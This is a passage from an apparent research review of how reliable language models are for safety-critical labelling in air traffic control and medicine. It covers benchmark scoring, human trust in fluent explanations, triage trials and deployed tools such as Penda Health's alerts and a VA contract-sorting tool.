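$$G=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\ln(\varepsilon+m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

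Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of a required detail, *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, and *ε* is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. This study gives callsigns and runways a weight of 1, taxiways 0.8 and greetings 0. The invented instruction scores 64% on a weighted average but only 1.6% on the geometric score if the runway is wrong, and 100% on both if only the greeting is wrong.

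The researchers tested eight models on 500 messages from American and European air traffic. The models received definitions of the categories but no worked examples.

| Model | F1 | Weighted average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
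| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* treats the gap between F1 and the geometric score as evidence that ordinary measures overstate reliability. But for most of the models, the weighted average is at least as high as F1, so the drop comes mainly from the geometric formula, which would lower the score of any model that made mistakes. The changes in ranking are more informative. For example, GPT-4o mini ranks slightly above Claude Haiku 4.5 by F1 but well below it on the geometric score.

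Some of the mistakes were also less dangerous than they look. The test required each detail to have exactly the right boundaries, so a model could lose credit for keeping "turn left heading two eight zero" in one piece instead of separating the turn from the heading. GPT-5.4 had the correct number somewhere in its output for 86 of 93 headings. But the models also often dropped conditions, such as "after passing RIVER" in an instruction to climb, and a pilot who missed that condition would climb too early.

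### Misjudging the risk of a pilot's mistake

Pilots repeat instructions back to the controller, who listens for errors. In a second test, Chang and colleagues gave models 1,000 pairs of instructions and readbacks and asked them to classify each readback as correct or as a high, critical or extreme risk. A readback of 5,000 feet instead of 4,000, for example, was critical. The table shows how often the models chose the right level and how often they chose one too low.

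| Model | Right level | Level too low |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 93.6% | 8.0% |

Qwen-Plus and GPT-4o mini had almost the same geometric score for understanding instructions, and their accuracy here differed by less than five points, but GPT-4o mini underrated the risk nine times as often. It underrated the risk of 459 readbacks, which is about two thirds of the faulty ones, since 300 of the readbacks were correct and had no risk to underrate.

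Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B made it far more accurate, but the number of readbacks whose risk it underrated rose from 31 to 80, even though the fine-tuning gave extra weight to serious errors. The original model's lower count is not much of an advantage, because it apparently rated many readbacks as more serious than they were. A controller would still prefer the fine-tuned model for most purposes, but should know that it underrates risk more often.

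### Nearly equal accuracy, unequal safety scores

In *FLY-EVAL++*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar discrepancy in a prediction task. Models received data from a light aircraft and predicted its speed, altitude and other values one second later. The researchers screened 66 models on whether they returned complete answers in the required format, and scored 21 of them for accuracy and safety.

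DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 91.8% and 92.6%, but their safety scores were 64.5% and 92.7%. The accuracy measure divides each error by the full range of the quantity. The study lists a range of 61,000 feet for altitude, so a 10-foot error counts as less than 0.02%. But the safety measure gives full marks for an altitude error below 1 foot and none for an error of 10 feet or more.

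The gap in safety also depended on how much information the models had. When they saw three consecutive states of the aircraft instead of one, DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.0% for safety and Gemini 3 Pro 98.4%. An organisation that has consecutive states but tests models only on single ones could reject a model that would work well with its data.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dietzsch and Shiguemori, 2026) compared the accuracy and confidence of versions of Gemini and ChatGPT in classifying images of flight paths to identify suspicious aircraft. The more accurate model reached 96%, against 75% for a conventional neural network, but was systematically overconfident. The other gave less confident answers in ambiguous cases, which the researchers considered more useful to a human operator. They recommend models with high recall for automated systems. But an overconfident model may be more dangerous there, because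 no person is checking its answers and its confidence may be the only signal that someone should. Two models are too few to show that accuracy and overconfidence generally go together.

### Who sets the weights, and how much they matter

The weights in these studies are the judgements of particular controllers. The Changi test used five controllers from one tower in Beijing, while *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* used ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. The two groups agreed that callsigns and runways matter most, but conditions have a weight of 0.95 in the Changi test and 0.5 in the later study. The difference may reflect the setting, since the Changi messages concern aircraft on the ground, where an order to stop at a boundary can prevent a collision.

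Ratings on a fixed scale also compress large differences. In the Changi test, a runway has a weight of 0.95 and a radio frequency 0.30, so three or four wrong frequencies count as much as one wrong runway. A wrong frequency usually delays a pilot a little, while a wrong runway can kill hundreds of people. The ratings measure severity but leave out the chance that someone notices the error before it does harm, so they cannot replace the costs a service needs to set a threshold with Elkan's rule.

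The weights had little effect on the geometric score. When Chang and colleagues weighted every detail equally, GPT-5.4's score fell only from 0.54 to 0.53, and the models' ranking barely changed. The choice of which details a model must get right mattered much more. When they made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.71 and GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

The researchers also chose the constant *ε*, and they report that changing it did not affect their averages. That is surprising, because it can greatly change the score for a single instruction. In one of their examples, a model misses only the radio frequency and scores 0.15. With *ε* at 0.001, the same answer would score 0.32.

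Controllers' opinions offer some check on these choices. Controllers rated 200 model outputs for acceptability, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with F1. Even the geometric score leaves more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

Wu and colleagues took some of their safety limits from aviation standards but list no source for others. They also tried a looser definition of safety that required only that predicted values stay within broad absolute limits. Under this definition, all the models scored the same on predictions of the next three seconds. Whether models' safety scores differ can therefore depend on what the test counts as unsafe.

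### From test scenarios to a working airport

Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, had six models read weather reports and pilots' radio calls and classify each situation as normal or dangerous. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, were typically above 0.85. The researchers wrote the scenarios for the test, and about two thirds were dangerous, a far larger share than in normal traffic.

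Suppose a model catches 90% of dangerous situations and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. In a test where two thirds of the cases are dangerous, about 95% of its alarms are real. At an airport where 10 of 1,000 situations are dangerous, the same model would raise 9 real alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% would be real. Controllers or pilots might soon start ignoring its alarms. The readback test has the same limitation, since the researchers introduced errors into 70% of its readbacks. Chang and colleagues caution against using it to estimate how often errors occur in live traffic or whether a model is ready for use.

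Most of the tests also gave the models clean transcripts, while a real system would have to use noisy radio speech. In the Changi study, Chang and colleagues ran the original recordings through five speech-recognition programs and gave the resulting text to GPT-4o mini. Its action score fell from 0.45 to 0.07 or lower, and the share of messages it understood completely was zero with all five programs.

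## Experiments with people: how fluent answers affect trust

A person often reviews a model's label before anyone acts on it. A nurse may read a triage model's explanation before deciding whether to send an ambulance, and a doctor may read a suggested diagnosis before ordering treatment. This review protects patients only if the person can tell which labels are wrong. An explanation that is equally persuasive whether the label is right or wrong adds little safety.

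*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice to act on advice. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking people how likely an answer is to be right, and reliance by checking whether they follow it.

### Easy reading and judgements of truth

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy information feels to take in. Good writing usually increases it, and so does a clear typeface or having seen the sentence before.

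Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, asked 229 students to judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". The statements appeared on a white screen, some in colours that are easy to read (blue or red) and others in colours that are harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read.

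The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, an easy-to-read statement would get a higher rating than a hard-to-read one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour made no difference. Later experiments found the same tendency with clearer typefaces. Repetition has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues estimated at 0.49 standard deviations in a 2010 analysis of 70 studies.

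People can also unlearn the association between easy reading and truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate easy reading with falsehood, and the training was harder when the ease came from repetition than from colour contrast. But a chatbot user has little chance to learn this rule, because nearly all answers are easy to read, whether right or wrong.

These experiments used single sentences on topics such as geography, so they are weak evidence about a doctor reading a page of medical reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors more likely to accept automated advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

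### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues came closer to a direct test by varying the explanations that people read. They compared the model's token-probability confidence in an answer, which participants never saw, with how likely participants thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation.

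In the study, 301 participants each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. For the trivia, the researchers measured the model's confidence with P(True).

In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

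| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at judging the answers. The models had much better information about their own errors, but their explanations did not convey it to readers. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not judge the answers significantly better.

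Readers were also worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The size of this error depends partly on the researchers' choice of questions, which covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been overconfident. The selection does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

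In the second experiment, 179 participants read explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but did not help them spot errors. Across the three models, the average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

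All the explanations were fluent, so the experiment shows the effect of a larger amount of fluent text, not of better writing. If an organisation asks a model for fuller explanations, its staff may therefore trust the model's labels more without being better at catching the wrong ones.

### When the wording matches the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. Readers had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in "I am somewhat sure" and the most in "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than readers of the usual explanations.

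But their decisions did not improve. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help someone who has no better answer. The experiment did not let participants pass a question to an expert, as a nurse would with a doubtful label, so it probably understates the practical value of honest wording.

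*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Their own experiment found no benefit from showing uncertainty as scores or highlights. The 192 participants, all with degrees and none in medical jobs, answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it in different forms.

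| Uncertainty display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often overall, whereas a warning should make them agree less often. People who saw a score for each reasoning step clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches than people who saw no scores, so the scores may have replaced independent checking.

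The displays used the model's own estimates, which the researchers did not select for quality. Such estimates are often too high for wrong answers, so the experiment is a fair test of typical displays but not a good basis for judging accurate ones.

### Doubt about the right answers

Expressed uncertainty can also make people reject good advice. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also made them more likely to reject right ones. In the table above, people who saw one score for the whole answer agreed with fewer right answers than people who saw no score, although the study did not establish that the score caused this.

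In emergency triage, such rejections can do more harm than good. Classifier B from the earlier example catches 95 of the 100 emergencies among 1,000 calls. If a general warning led dispatchers to reverse 10% of its labels at random, they would on average catch 0.5 of the 5 emergencies it missed but dismiss 9.5 of the 95 it caught, raising the number of missed emergencies from 5 to 14. A warning is useful only if it makes dispatchers doubt mainly the labels that are wrong.

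People may also misunderstand what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions carried a confidence label, a percentage or sources. These indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Participants only rated a conversation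 that someone else had supposedly had, so the experiment measured whether they trusted the chatbot, not whether they would rely on it.

### The Oxford trial of chatbots for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the largest test of reliance in a safety-critical task. The University of Oxford led the randomised trial, which recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

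Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 responses.

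The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant: mentions a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

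Participants did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose a course of action about as well, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

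### How much of the gap is about trust

The table shows roughly where the loss occurred. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but one came up in only 69% of conversations. So about 26 percentage points were lost before a participant had a correct suggestion to accept or reject, and at least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

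Poor exchange of information explains the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the participant's opening message left out important details in 16 of them. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two people with the severe-headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions, but only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

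The second loss could involve trust, but it does not seem to come from trusting the chatbot too much. A participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have got credit 69% of the time, because at least one of the conditions was relevant in that share of conversations. Participants had difficulty choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The trial did not determine how often they disbelieved a correct suggestion, preferred a wrong one or failed to write the correct one down.

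Some evidence points to misplaced trust. When asked to explain their choices, two participants seemed to treat the chatbot as a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Although GPT-4o users did no better than the control group, they were more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes. But they were no more confident in their own decisions.

The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. A health service therefore cannot replace a trial with its own users with either test.

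### Radiologists and wrong diagnoses

Professionals can check a label against their own knowledge, but they still accept many wrong labels. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and a scan. A control group worked alone, and the others saw a GPT-4 diagnosis in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation, as well as the diagnosis, was correct.

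| Format | Average length | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 209 words | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The other two formats did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. For the list of five diagnoses, the figures refer to the first one.

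The list and the step-by-step reasoning were similarly long but had very different effects, so length cannot explain these results. Spitzer and colleagues argue that reasoning gives an expert something to check, whereas a list of five can seem complete and discourage the reader from considering anything else. This may be why long explanations did not help Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who mostly lacked the knowledge to check them.

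However, the comparison is limited because GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with the list, and these were not all the same cases. Some of its wrong diagnoses may have been more plausible than others. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

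### Citations and risk figures

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said that explanations, sources and inconsistencies influenced whether they relied on ChatGPT. In a small first study, their final answers agreed with ChatGPT in 9 of the 13 cases where it was wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested cited sources with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether each citation supported the system's answer and could then change their own.

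Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table covers the cases where accepting or rejecting the advice mattered most.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: abandoned the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

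The physicians had good reason to look for supportive citations. When most of those who rated a question found at least one, the system was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But because these citations usually accompany correct answers, they can be especially misleading when the answer is wrong. The physicians also rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong, so more caution about citations could lead them to reject more of it.

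Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by an answer may have been more inclined to see its citation as supportive, so the table does not prove that citations caused the changes. The number of wrong answers is also small.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested the effect of numerical risk estimates instead. Twenty trainee radiologists read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with a percentage labelled with a phrase such as "AI estimated malignancy risk". The researchers deliberately made the percentage misleading in about half of the reports. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step 77% of the time with a suitable figure and 45% with a misleading one. For advanced trainees, the rates were 91%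 and 89%. When a misleading figure accompanied a cancer, the less experienced trainees were right in 12 of 25 evaluations.

The study had no group without AI figures, so it cannot separate the harm done by bad figures from the benefit of good ones. Experience also does not always protect people so well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system for reading mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

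### What written cases and paid volunteers leave out

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases or structured tasks. A written case supplies the important facts. A real patient may be frightened or in pain, but also knows far more about what the pain feels like than someone reading a written case. The Oxford trial could therefore overstate or understate how well patients use chatbots. It also used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

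Paid volunteers have little to lose from a wrong answer and little time to learn how a model behaves. Participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues spent an average of 24 minutes on the study. Someone who uses the same tool every day might learn which cases it gets wrong, or might stop checking after hundreds of correct labels. Whether people stop checking is hard to test when half the answers are wrong, as in that experiment, because people stay careful when they see frequent errors.

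A trial in ordinary care found less sign that doctors relied on a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell them apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, the classifier could have missed a few cases in which doctors accepted a wrong assessment.

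## Deployed systems: what field evidence and incidents show

Researchers can test a live product with invented cases, follow a service while it treats real patients, or investigate errors that have come to light. Invented cases have agreed answers but involve no real patients. When researchers follow a working service, someone has to judge afterwards which labels were wrong. Incident reports describe real failures, but they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

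### ChatGPT Health and the most urgent cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) used 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. The team ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading opinion, such as a friend's reassurance.

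Three physicians independently chose the right level of urgency for each vignette and agreed closely. The table covers the 30 vignettes for which they accepted only one level.

| Right advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

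In 33 of the 64 responses to emergency cases (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice was too urgent in 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care, although it referred none of those patients to an emergency department.

The 51.6% figure for emergencies is based on only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses. One reviewer objected, in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, that the variations had hardly changed the advice, so the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times. The 51.6% is therefore strong evidence of a problem with one asthma scenario, but we can infer little from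 it about emergencies in general.

The explanations in the asthma cases were fluent and identified the relevant warning sign. ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then gave the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason to wait. A doctor could spot the mistake, but a patient might find the argument sensible. ChatGPT Health also had to state its confidence each time. A reviewer asked whether that confidence was related to the errors, but there is no answer in the article's main text.

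A separate safety feature, a banner with a crisis line, was also inconsistent. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the patient gave no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when the patient added normal results, which had no bearing on the danger.

### How the answer format changes the error rate

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had designed the product for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the product had reached millions.

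In the test, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and was instructed not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged which letter each free-text answer corresponded to.

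| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, while under-triage of emergencies tripled. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of these answers included advice to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading, which are lost when the answer is reduced to one letter.

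A model can also choose the wrong lettered option when it would give the right advice in free text. In a smaller experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models a different asthma case 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the letter for emergency care only 4 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended it in all 25 free-text answers but never chose the letter. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A service that stores only the letter could therefore miss correct advice that the same model would have given in free text.

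Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so their critique does not rule out problems with it. Each format also produced a new answer, so the comparison cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. But a physician who reviewed a sample of answers disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately, which casts doubt on the label used to count most of the original errors.

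OpenAI has since changed its models, and says its free default model now performs about as well as its most advanced ones on its own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. With only 50 cases, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

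A developer can allow for this uncertainty by setting a limit before the test. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026), an assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent simulated cases, or 6.9%. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 5% for the assistant to pass, but it was 9.8%.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge. The model's instructions define each colour and give examples, and Penda adjusted these instructions after early versions raised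 too many red alerts.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits from early 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the officers at each clinic. For the others, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Physicians who did not know which group an officer was in then graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

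Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

The grades also provide a check on the colours. For each colour, the table shows how often physicians found an error in parts of a visit where that was the last colour the tool gave.

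| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked visits usefully for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not at all for tests. Physicians found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits with a green diagnosis, so green did not reliably rule out an error. Some of the errors they found may be differences of opinion, because two physicians grading the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained one.

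At first, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see it. After Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed officers how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% among officers who had the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

### Fewer errors on paper, no clear change for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested whether patients did better when their clinical officers had the tool. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days (such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care), occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences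 between officers and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to notes from officers who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. The higher ratings may partly reflect better documentation, since the tool prompts officers to write more.

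Expert physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. In at least 439 of the 716, an officer ignored some or all of a sound alert. This minimum assumes that the 716 include every alert rated neutral or worse and every alert followed fully. Officers at Penda neglected good advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, which was the danger in the experiments with radiologists.

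The experts reviewed only red alerts, so their ratings do not measure how often the tool stayed green when it should have warned. They found no link between the tool and any of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths. Agweyu and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the tool is safe, because detecting a modest difference in such rare events could require more than 100,000 patients.

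Evidence from triage itself is more varied. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026), which covered about 1,500 children, GPT-4o chose the same urgency level as physicians in 76.1% of cases, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3. These figures measure agreement with physicians, who can also be wrong. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a review that includes tools older than today's language models, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate counted under-triage only when it could cause harm, so the range partly reflects different definitions.

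### Veterans' contracts and immigration recruits

In June 2025, ProPublica published an investigation of a tool that sorted contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, had built the first version on his second day. It used older OpenAI models to flag more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them.

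The tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. Its instructions did not explain how the VA works or which services the law requires. ProPublica found that they also did not define "core medical/benefits", one of the categories the model had to apply. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. At least two dozen of the flagged contracts were later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research.

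Lavingia admitted there were mistakes but said that VA staff corrected the values and that no contract ended without human review. The VA also described several rounds of review. Employees told ProPublica that staff sometimes had little time to defend a contract, and one recalled having just a few hours. An internal email limited their answers to 255 characters. The employees' accounts and the email concern reviews from before Lavingia's tool, so it is unclear how thoroughly anyone checked its labels or whether a label caused any particular cancellation.

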